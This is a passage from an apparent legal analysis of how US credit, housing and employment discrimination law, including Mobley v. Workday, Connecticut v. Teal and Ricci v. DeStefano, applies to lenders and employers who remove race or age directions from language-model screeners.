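Under the old commentary, all three lenders would have had to justify the default rate once an applicant showed the disparity. Under the new comment, only Lender C has clearly broken the law. Lender B's position depends on whether knowing about an effect amounts to intending it. The Supreme Court held that it does not in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional equal protection case. The decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the effect, not merely in spite of it. Courts would probably apply a similar standard to lenders.

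If engineers removed the race direction from all three copies of the model, each could pass a paired test. The test would show that names no longer affected the decisions, but it would give the same result for Lender C as for Lender A. These two lenders differ in why they chose the default rate, and the evidence of their reasons is in emails, meeting notes and staff members' memories.

Some statistics can also be relevant to intent. A variable that fails a close-proxy test like the one Relman Colfax ran on Upstart's model has no obvious innocent purpose, so a lender would find it harder to explain. But a useful variable can still be a pretext, as it may be for Lender C.

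Duke Power would have won in Griggs under a rule like comment 6(a)-2, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the company's requirements.

### What erasure is worth under an intent standard

Evidence from erasure is relevant to more of the legal question under the new credit rule than it was before. A lender that passed a paired test still had to explain the difference between 60% and 42% under the effects test, but the intent test doesn't require it to justify that difference merely because it exists. If an applicant mainly alleges that the model marked people down for having Black names, a well-designed paired test on the lender's own prompts could defeat most of the claim.

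The edit is most useful if the model failed the test beforehand. Suppose a lender discovers that its language model approves applications with Black names less often. Nobody at the lender wanted this, and the model has no intentions in the legal sense, so it is unclear whether the lender has committed disparate treatment. If the lender keeps using the model unchanged, an applicant can argue that it has chosen to let race affect its decisions. Removing the race direction and confirming that the gap has gone makes that argument much weaker for later decisions, but applicants whom the unedited model turned down could still sue.

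The CFPB's commentary on credit scoring fits language models poorly. It assumes that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and that disparate treatment is more likely when staff also use their discretion. That is reasonable for a formula that adds points for income and repayment history, but language models can treat otherwise identical applications differently by race, as Karvonen and Marks's résumé tests showed. A lender that relies on this assumption without running a paired test could easily be wrong.

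The word "advantaging" in the comment also matters, because a lender that erases race from its model so that names stop affecting decisions isn't trying to favour anyone, while one that adjusts the edit until more Black applicants qualify might be. *Ricci v. DeStefano* and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on Title VII address whether that kind of correction is itself discrimination.

Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. Others asked it to declare that a statistical gap alone can't prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined both requests and left the second question to the courts. Lenders therefore have no assurance that they can safely measure their disparities or ignore them.

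### Mortgages and *Inclusive Communities*

In 2015, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, concerned tax credits for low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit complained that Texas kept the city segregated by awarding too many credits to projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to projects in mostly white suburbs.

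The justices relied most on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". They also noted that all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question by the time Congress amended the Act in 1988 had accepted disparate-impact claims, and that Congress left those rulings in place.

The decision also contains what Nixon Peabody (2026) calls "safeguards" against abusive claims. The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes a statistical disparity, not just show that the disparity exists. When the Texas case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not done this. A borrower who challenges a language model may find this easier, since the lender can run the model with and without a given input. But the borrower would first need access to the model or its results.

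In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts. It had adopted them in 2013, narrowed them in 2020 in a rule that a federal court blocked before it took effect, and reinstated the original version in 2023. In August, HUD (2026) reopened the comment period and proposed similar changes to its rules for recipients of federal housing money. No final rule on the January proposal had turned up by early December.

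Deleting the regulations would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the statute. HUD says its proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". The change would mostly affect who brings cases. HUD now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, so borrowers with disparate-impact claims may have to rely more on private lawsuits and state agencies.

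A bank that uses one edited model for both mortgages and credit cards could therefore face different federal tests for the same disparity. If the model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a rejected mortgage applicant can demand that the bank justify the disparity under the Fair Housing Act, but a rejected credit-card applicant can't do so under the new Regulation B. Some commenters on the CFPB's rule expected banks to keep testing for disparate impact because of the Fair Housing Act and state law.

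### State rules on automated decisions

On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in new guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). State rules differ considerably in what they cover and how they treat proxies.

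California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated employment decisions that took effect on October 1, 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected attribute, without mentioning intent or specifying how close the correlation must be. Using a proxy is illegal only if its use discriminates, either by intent or by effect, and an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects as a business necessity.

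Under the California rules, a court can also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what the results were, and how the employer responded. An employer that removed a race direction could present its paired tests as evidence. An applicant could answer that the tests were too narrow, for example because they changed only names and never compared results across real applicants.

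An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The legislature did not define "proxy". An employer that deliberately used ZIP codes to avoid Black applicants would clearly break the law. It is less clear whether using ZIP codes to find people who live nearby would violate the ZIP code ban, though the ban on discriminatory effects could still apply.

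A model could still read and use ZIP codes after a race direction is removed, so deleting addresses from applications is a simpler way to comply with the ZIP-code ban and easier to prove. But if the employer adds each applicant's commuting time, the model may infer much of the same information about neighbourhoods. The employer would then have to rely on the model's results to show that it complied with the ban on discriminatory effects.

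The Illinois ban may also complicate testing. The method Meta used to estimate race combines surnames with ZIP codes, so an employer that used it to check its own results would be using ZIP codes to stand in for race. The ban concerns hiring and other employment decisions, so it probably doesn't cover an audit that affects no applicant, but the wording leaves some doubt.

New Jersey has the broadest of these rules. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact regulations that cover employment, housing, credit and other areas, including the use of automated tools. A practice with a disparate impact must be necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and it can still be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. A student lender in New Jersey still faces an effects test, even though the CFPB no longer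 applies one.

| Rule | Is correlation enough? | Is intent needed? | Would removing a race direction satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal credit rule, comment 6(a)-2 | No | Yes | Partly: it can show that names don't affect decisions, but not why the lender chose a correlated variable |
| Fair Housing Act, disparate impact | No, the policy must cause a disparity and lack justification | No | Only if it removes the disparity, or the lender can justify what remains |
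| California employment rules | Enough to make a feature a proxy, but its use must also discriminate | No | Not by itself, though tests of the edited model count as evidence |
| Illinois ban on ZIP codes as proxies | Unclear | Unclear | No, if the model can still use the ZIP code |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | No, the practice must cause a disparity and lack justification | No | Only if it removes the disparity, or the employer or lender can justify what remains |

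An edit that equalised results across groups could do more to satisfy the effects-based rules than one that only stopped names from affecting results, but no experiment on language models has shown this for real applicants.

### Colorado and the federal campaign against state AI laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than the other states' laws, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer could have pointed to a well-tested edit as part of that care.

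Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) notes that a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the required risk programs and impact assessments, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

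Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It requires disclosure and documentation and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Editing a model's activations would not meet any of these duties. The law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify an employer or vendor for its own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). An employer that buys an edited model therefore has good reason to test it before relying on the vendor's assurances.

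The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. The state's attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and that nobody has defined those terms.

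In a proposed policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" the outputs of AI models to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Removing a race direction deliberately alters a model's outputs, so an employer that did it to comply with a state law might seem to fall within this warning.

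However, the warning is based on deception, which normally requires a claim or omission likely to mislead consumers. A company that edited a model and sold it as unaltered would be at more risk than an employer that openly edited its own screening tool. The statement was also only a proposal, and it does not repeal any state's discrimination law.

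## Mobley v. Workday: how a court examines an automated screener

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched American lawsuit over automated hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in February 2023, and as of December 2026 no court had decided whether its tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can sue, which companies they can sue and what evidence they can demand. A vendor or employer that had removed race directions from its model would face the same questions.

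### The allegations

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, one of the colleges Karvonen and Marks used to signal race. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him.

The order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) describes some of Mobley's applications, including one for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application. Some employers also required a personality test, and Mobley said people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on it.

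The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this. If the allegation is true, the tools could reproduce past hiring patterns, much as Facebook's tool did when researchers gave it a list of Facebook's own staff.

### The 2024 ruling on vendors

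Workday argued that the discrimination statutes cover employers and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. In July 2024 she ruled that the new version could proceed because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants.

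Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She also considered a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that those employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable for it without agent liability.

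Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed because of the alleged pattern of rejections, its timing and the allegations of biased training data. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination on race and age, though Mobley can ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerges. She accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred his race and age from his attendance at Morehouse and his graduation year. But he had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate, and awareness of unequal effects was not enough. The alleged ability to infer race, which erasure is meant to remove, was therefore not enough to sustain the intent claims.

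That pattern is enough for a complaint but would be weak proof at trial. According to plaintiffs' figures reported by Columbus' BIN 1230, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had that average chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would have been less than 1 in 2,000. With a 2% chance each time, it would have been about 13%. One person's record also can't separate the effects of race, age, disability and qualifications.

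On a motion to dismiss, the court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the judge did not have to weigh this evidence. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing compares such a motion to asking "So what?"

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide *collective action* for age discrimination claims, which lets people with similar claims choose to join the case. Mobley's proposed group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

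Workday warned that this could involve hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", HR Dive reported. In July 2025 she also included applicants screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

Mobley had to meet only a low bar at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. He had to allege a unified policy, and the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was enough. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this is the first of two steps. After both sides gather evidence, the employer usually asks the court to break up the collective, and the court examines more closely whether its members belong together.

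### The race claim dismissed in June 2026

Three more plaintiffs had joined the case by 2026, and one of them, FaithLinh Rowe, added a claim that the tools disadvantaged Asian American applicants. Lin dismissed that claim on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the earlier race allegations had covered only Black applicants, and that the plaintiffs had never sought permission to add a claim about another group. Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools disadvantage Asian Americans, and Mobley's race claim on behalf of Black applicants continues.

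Lin also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. But she let the claims under California law proceed, even for plaintiffs who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

### Medical leave as a correlated feature

The June ruling also allowed Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, to proceed with her claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Lin had dismissed the claim in March because the complaint didn't explain how Workday's tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Bussing thought the tools were unlikely to reveal that an applicant had cancer or asthma.

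According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs then alleged that hiring tools can pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", which often go along with such conditions. Lin allowed the claim to proceed on that basis, but she did not find that Workday's tools work this way.

A tool could disadvantage Hughes in two ways. It could infer from an eight-month gap that an applicant has been ill and lower the score for that reason. Or it could lower the score of everyone with a gap, including parents and people who had lost their jobs, without representing illness. If gaps are more common among people with serious illnesses, the second approach can still screen them out more often than other applicants.

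Erasing a disability direction might fix the first tool. But if engineers found the direction from paired applications with the same employment dates, the edit could leave the penalty for employment gaps in place. To test for that penalty, they would have to vary the gap and compare results for people with and without disabilities.

### Who gets to see the bias tests

Workday says it tests its products for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the testing data. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand it over, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data and that the purpose of the testing was to provide legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. Mentioning the bias testing in a public fact sheet did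 not waive the privilege.

The order gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their tests, but courts generally don't let a party use some privileged results in its defence while withholding the rest. An employer that wants to show its edited model passed a paired test will probably have to disclose how it ran the test, and perhaps the versions that failed. If it keeps the results secret, it can't use them as evidence of care under rules like California's.

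Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Yet some of the customers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs need data like this to calculate each group's selection rate, so they may struggle to prove a disparity even if one exists.

The plaintiffs did win access to the reports Workday files with the government about its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

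### The fight over certification

The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14, 2026 to certify the case as a class action. In January the judge had questioned whether their lawyers could handle one, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel" (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

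Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case covers three features built by two companies and trained on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age collective. The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages, and their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

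These are serious problems for the plaintiffs, because a disparate-impact claim must connect a particular practice to a disparity. Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants in the case report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better comparison would measure each group's pass rate with the feature on and off. If older applicants passed at 30% with it on and 40% with it off, while younger applicants passed at 40% either way, the feature would be suspect even if every rejected applicant received the same email.

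A hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

### A defence based on erasure

Workday says publicly that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (HR Dive). An employer that had removed a race direction could go further and say that its model no longer used even inferred race. No reported ruling in *Mobley* deals with erasure or steering, and no well-known court or agency decision accepts or rejects either as a defence. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed warning about altered outputs concerns deception. The defence therefore has to be judged by the ordinary three-step test.

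The hypothetical employer's edited model treats a résumé the same under either name, but it passes 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants.

The court first examines the racial disparity. A model without race information can still cause one, for example if its score rewards employee referrals and white applicants have more of them. The employer might argue otherwise, but the difference between 60% and 42% remains evidence against it.

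The edit helps at this step only if it narrows that difference, and it affects only decisions made after it, so the employer needs separate figures for the periods before and after the edit. The employer could also challenge the comparison by showing, for example, that many rejected applicants lacked a licence the job requires, but that argument would be just as strong without the edit.

At the second step, business necessity, the employer has to justify whatever still affects the score after the edit. The edit itself shows at most that one factor has been removed. If the model rewards referrals, long tenure and certain colleges, the employer needs evidence that these predict performance in the job.

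A general benchmark can't provide that evidence. Karvonen and Marks's edited models kept most of their MMLU scores, but a model can answer exam questions well and still be bad at predicting who will make a good supervisor. Similarly, if a job posting requires a diploma that the job doesn't need, as Duke Power's rule did, a feature that accurately matches résumés to the posting only enforces the unjustified requirement.

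The usual evidence is a validation study. The employer could record the edited model's scores for 300 new employees, and a year later check whether those with higher scores did the work better. Because editing changes scores, the employer needs to test the version it uses. It should also measure the work itself where it can. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. A validation study of new employees also can't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

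At the third step, the edit may help the applicant instead. If the employer still uses the unedited model, the applicant can propose the edited one as the less discriminatory alternative, but must also show that the employer refuses to adopt it. If a vendor offered the edited version as a setting and the employer left it off after learning of the results, the applicant would have better evidence of refusal than if the edit existed only in a research paper.

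If the employer already uses the edited model, the applicant can look for an even fairer one, such as a version that also ignores referrals. The search works as it does for lenders, though the existing edit may leave less room for improvement.

### Connecticut v. Teal and the bottom line

At step one, an employer could instead try pointing to its final hires. Suppose the model passes 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 210 of 500 Black applicants, and recruiters then hire 60 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black applicants. The hiring rate for each group is 6%.

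The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. Four Black employees who were already doing the job provisionally failed the exam and sued. Shortly before trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of Black rate to white rate |
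|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The exam fell short of the four-fifths rule, but Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate overall. The state argued that this "bottom line" defeated the discrimination claim. The Court disagreed, five to four, because Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete. Promoting other Black employees did not restore that opportunity to the four whom the exam had excluded, so the state still had to show that the exam was related to the job.

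In the hypothetical case, the 290 Black applicants whom the model rejected could likewise challenge the model, even though the final hiring rates are equal. An employer therefore can't rely on recruiters to offset an unequal screen. If recruiters do so by favouring Black applicants at interview, white applicants may also have a claim, for disparate treatment.

How *Teal* applies inside a model is less clear. The exam in *Teal* was a separate barrier that people passed or failed, while a language model combines hundreds of details into one score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets applicants challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its elements can't be separated for analysis. That description would fit many language models, though an employer might reply that engineers can test the effect of a single detail by changing it. *Teal* also fits less closely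 if recruiters see the score but remain free to interview anyone, which is how Workday describes its customers' hiring.

### Age claims

Some of the rules on age are easier on employers. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers challenged a pay plan that gave proportionally larger raises to officers with less than five years' service. The Supreme Court accepted the city's explanation that it needed to match pay in nearby towns. The Court added that this defense, unlike business necessity, doesn't depend on whether the employer could have met its goal in a less harmful way.

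An applicant who produces a fairer edited model therefore can't win an age case on that basis alone. But the employer has to prove that the factor it relied on was reasonable, as the Supreme Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). Under the EEOC's 2012 regulations, relevant considerations include whether the employer measured the harm to older workers and took steps to reduce it. If good tests showed that an edit narrowed the age gap, the edit could be useful evidence.

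Courts also disagree about whether job applicants can bring age-based impact claims. The relevant clause of Title VII mentions "applicants for employment", but the matching clause in the age statute refers only to an employer's "employees". The Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh Circuit in 2019 read this as excluding applicants. In the Seventh Circuit case, *Kleber v. CareFusion*, a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job that required at least three but no more than seven years of experience, and the court ruled that he could not bring an impact claim.

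On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's position that the statute does not cover applicants. Workday had argued that Congress tried and failed to amend the statute to cover them, and that judges no longer have to defer to the EEOC, which thinks the statute already does. According to HR Dive, Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed bills. She also found the EEOC's long-held view persuasive, though she had no duty to defer to it.

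In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. An immediate appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court could still reverse her later.

Intentional age discrimination raises a separate problem because age is closely tied to experience. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old employee a few weeks before his pension would have vested at ten years of service. The Supreme Court held that firing him to avoid the pension was not, by itself, disparate treatment based on age. It called age and years of service "analytically distinct" because an employee under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company, while an older colleague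 may have just been hired. But an employer that targets long-serving staff because it assumes they are old does discriminate by age.

Engineers who wanted to follow this distinction would remove age from a model and keep experience. They may be able to separate age from years at one employer, but separating it from total experience is much harder, because someone who has worked for 30 years is almost certainly over 40. Making the model's activations fully independent of age would destroy most of its information about experience. An edit based on résumés that differed only in birth date would probably leave that information in place, and a model that ranked applicants with less than seven years of experience higher would still reject most people over 50.

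Under *Hazen Paper*, that preference is probably not disparate treatment unless the employer used experience as a stand-in for age. The rejected applicants would need a disparate-impact claim, which Lin's ruling allows but the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits do not.

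## Ricci v. DeStefano and the 2026 Justice Department opinion: whether the correction is itself discrimination

Editing a model changes who gets an interview. When Karvonen and Marks edited Mistral, which had favoured Black applicants, its acceptance rate for them fell from about 46% to 33%. A Black applicant who would have passed before the edit could argue that the employer changed the model because of race. A white applicant could argue the same if an edit lowered the acceptance rate for white applicants. The leading case on this kind of correction is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned promotion exams for firefighters.

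### The New Haven exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write them. The firm interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed them about their work. It oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams wouldn't favour white candidates by accident.

| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Ratio to white pass rate |
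|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 (58%) | – |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 (32%) | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 (64%) | – |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 0.59 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers. Seventeen white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for immediate promotion to the 15 vacant posts, and no Black candidates were.

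Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After five meetings the civil service board split two to two, so the results did not count. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, is dyslexic. He had paid a neighbour to read the study materials onto tape and said he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

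The trial judge ruled for the city, partly because it had treated everyone alike by promoting nobody. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", and that its good intentions did not change this.

### A strong basis in evidence

New Haven argued that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim. The firefighters replied that an employer may never intentionally discriminate to avoid such a claim, or may do so only if it has actually violated the disparate-impact rule. The city wanted a good-faith belief to be enough. The Court chose a standard in between, under which an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

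New Haven did not meet that standard, although its ratios were far below four-fifths. A low ratio establishes only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The consultants' job analysis suggested that the exams were job-related, and the city had never asked for the technical report on the exams that its contract provided for.

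The city proposed three alternatives. It could have counted the written exam for 30% of the score instead of 60%, which would have put three Black candidates in contention, but no evidence showed that this would pick officers equally well. It could have tested candidates in simulated emergencies, but the main support for this was a few remarks from a competing consultant who had not studied the exams in detail. A separate ban ruled out the third alternative, rounding the scores.

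### The ban on adjusting scores

In 1991, Congress added Section 703(l) to Title VII. It forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). Congress was banning race norming, which meant ranking applicants only against others of their own racial group. A federal aptitude test had been scored this way, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with different raw scores could receive the same reported score.

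New Haven's less direct proposal, known as banding, was to round every score to the nearest whole number and treat candidates with the same number as tied. This would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. But the Supreme Court said that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have violated section 703(l), even though the same rounding would have applied to everyone. An employer that edits a model therefore can't rely only on having applied one formula to every applicant.

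Section 703(l) may not cover a résumé screener. The law professor Pauline Kim notes in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that courts might not call an algorithm a "test" if it uses information such as a résumé instead of answers to set tasks. Even then, the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply to the screener. Section 703(l) applies only to hiring and promotion, so it doesn't restrict lending.

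That general ban protects every group on the same terms. Marlean Ames alleged that her employer, Ohio's youth services department, had discriminated against her because she is straight. The federal appeals court required majority-group plaintiffs to meet a higher standard of evidence. All nine justices rejected that requirement in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim ‘reverse discrimination’ in employment* (2025) reports Justice Jackson's reasoning that Title VII gives every individual the same protection, so courts can't impose extra requirements on majority-group plaintiffs.

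### Editing out the effect of a name

Affine concept editing applies the same formula to everyone, but engineers need race labels to find the direction to edit. Moving every activation to the midpoint also usually shifts the two groups in opposite ways.

An applicant who lost an interview could call this a race-based alteration. The employer set out to change how the model handles race, and the change had opposite effects on the two groups. Anyone with access to both versions could run the same résumés through them and identify the applicants who lost interviews because of the change. Under section 703(m), also added in 1991, the applicant need only show that race was "a motivating factor" for an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it.

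The employer would answer that moving the scores in opposite directions eliminates a difference that should not have existed. Suppose a model scores a résumé at 72 under one name and 70 under another. Moving both scores to 71 removes a two-point racial advantage. After a successful edit, no applicant would have received a different decision under a different name, which is close to the Office of Legal Counsel's own reading of "because of". The applicant with the favoured name loses an advantage that Title VII never allowed the employer to give.

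The employer has the better argument if the edit works as intended. New Haven's exam had not scored anyone differently because of race, and the city threw out the results because of who passed. An employer that removes the effect of names is correcting unequal treatment and doesn't need to look at who passed. Deleting names from résumés is similar, and also requires someone to think about race. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using artificial scenarios, so an employer using their method doesn't have to record any applicant's race.

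*Ames* also makes it risky to leave such a model uncorrected. A white applicant whom the unedited Mistral rejected could bring a disparate-treatment claim without meeting a higher standard than other plaintiffs. Continuing to use the model after it fails a paired test could become evidence of intent, as with the lender that discovers a racial gap and keeps using its model.

However, the edit has to work. After editing, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction. If a gap like that were real, the employer would have a new problem of unequal treatment, and its intention to remove the old one would be a weak defence.

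Engineers also have to choose which value along the race direction to give every applicant. A paired test would show equal results whether they used the white average, the Black average or the midpoint. If the model's score were linear, the choice would add the same amount to every applicant's score and leave their ranking unchanged. Real models are not linear, so the choice might change the ranking. The midpoint has a technical justification, because it keeps activations within the range that later layers normally process. It would be much harder to defend trying several values and keeping the one that produced the best racial mix.

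The same distinction applies to the pass mark, which an employer may need to reset after editing the model. The employer can safely choose one new mark for all applicants that produces the number of interviews it wants. Section 703(l) explicitly bans separate marks for each group, at least if the screener counts as a test.

### Editing until the results match

Suppose the hypothetical employer's model now passes its paired test but still accepts 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 210 of 500 Black applicants. The employer can interview only 810 people. Its engineers use data from real applicants to find a second direction and strengthen the edit until the selection-rate ratio reaches 0.80. The model then accepts 578 white applicants and 232 Black applicants.

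At least 22 white applicants have lost interviews, and their claim would closely resemble Ricci's. Names had no effect before the second edit, so the employer can't say it was removing unequal treatment. It changed the model because of the racial distribution of the results. Meta's ad system made a similar correction when it adjusted bids to bring audiences closer to a target, but a court-approved settlement required the adjustments, and the ads were for housing.

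To defend the second edit under *Ricci*, the employer would need more than the original ratio of 0.70. A validation study might show that the old scores didn't predict job performance, or that the new version predicts it equally well. New Haven had no such evidence. But Black applicants whom the old model rejected could use the same study to challenge the employer's earlier decisions.

*Ricci* offers an employer that leaves the model unchanged some protection against disparate-impact claims. The Court said that if Black candidates sued over the exam results, New Haven could defend itself with strong evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment.

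The timing of the edit also matters. Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, "before administering a test or practice", how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that edits its model between hiring rounds can argue that it is designing the next test. Rescoring last month's applicants after seeing who passed would be closer to what New Haven did. However, applicants seldom know how a résumé screener scores them, so they have a weaker complaint about broken expectations than firefighters who studied for months under published rules.

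The majority did not say how far an employer can go at the design stage. In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Scalia wrote that a private employer would be discriminating if it intentionally designed its hiring practices to achieve the same end as a racial quota.

### Group labels used only in training

Erasure is one of several methods that use group labels to build a model but not to run it. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined a related family of methods, which train a model to equalise results across groups without showing it anyone's group when it makes decisions. They argue that such a model may be blind to group membership only in a technical sense.

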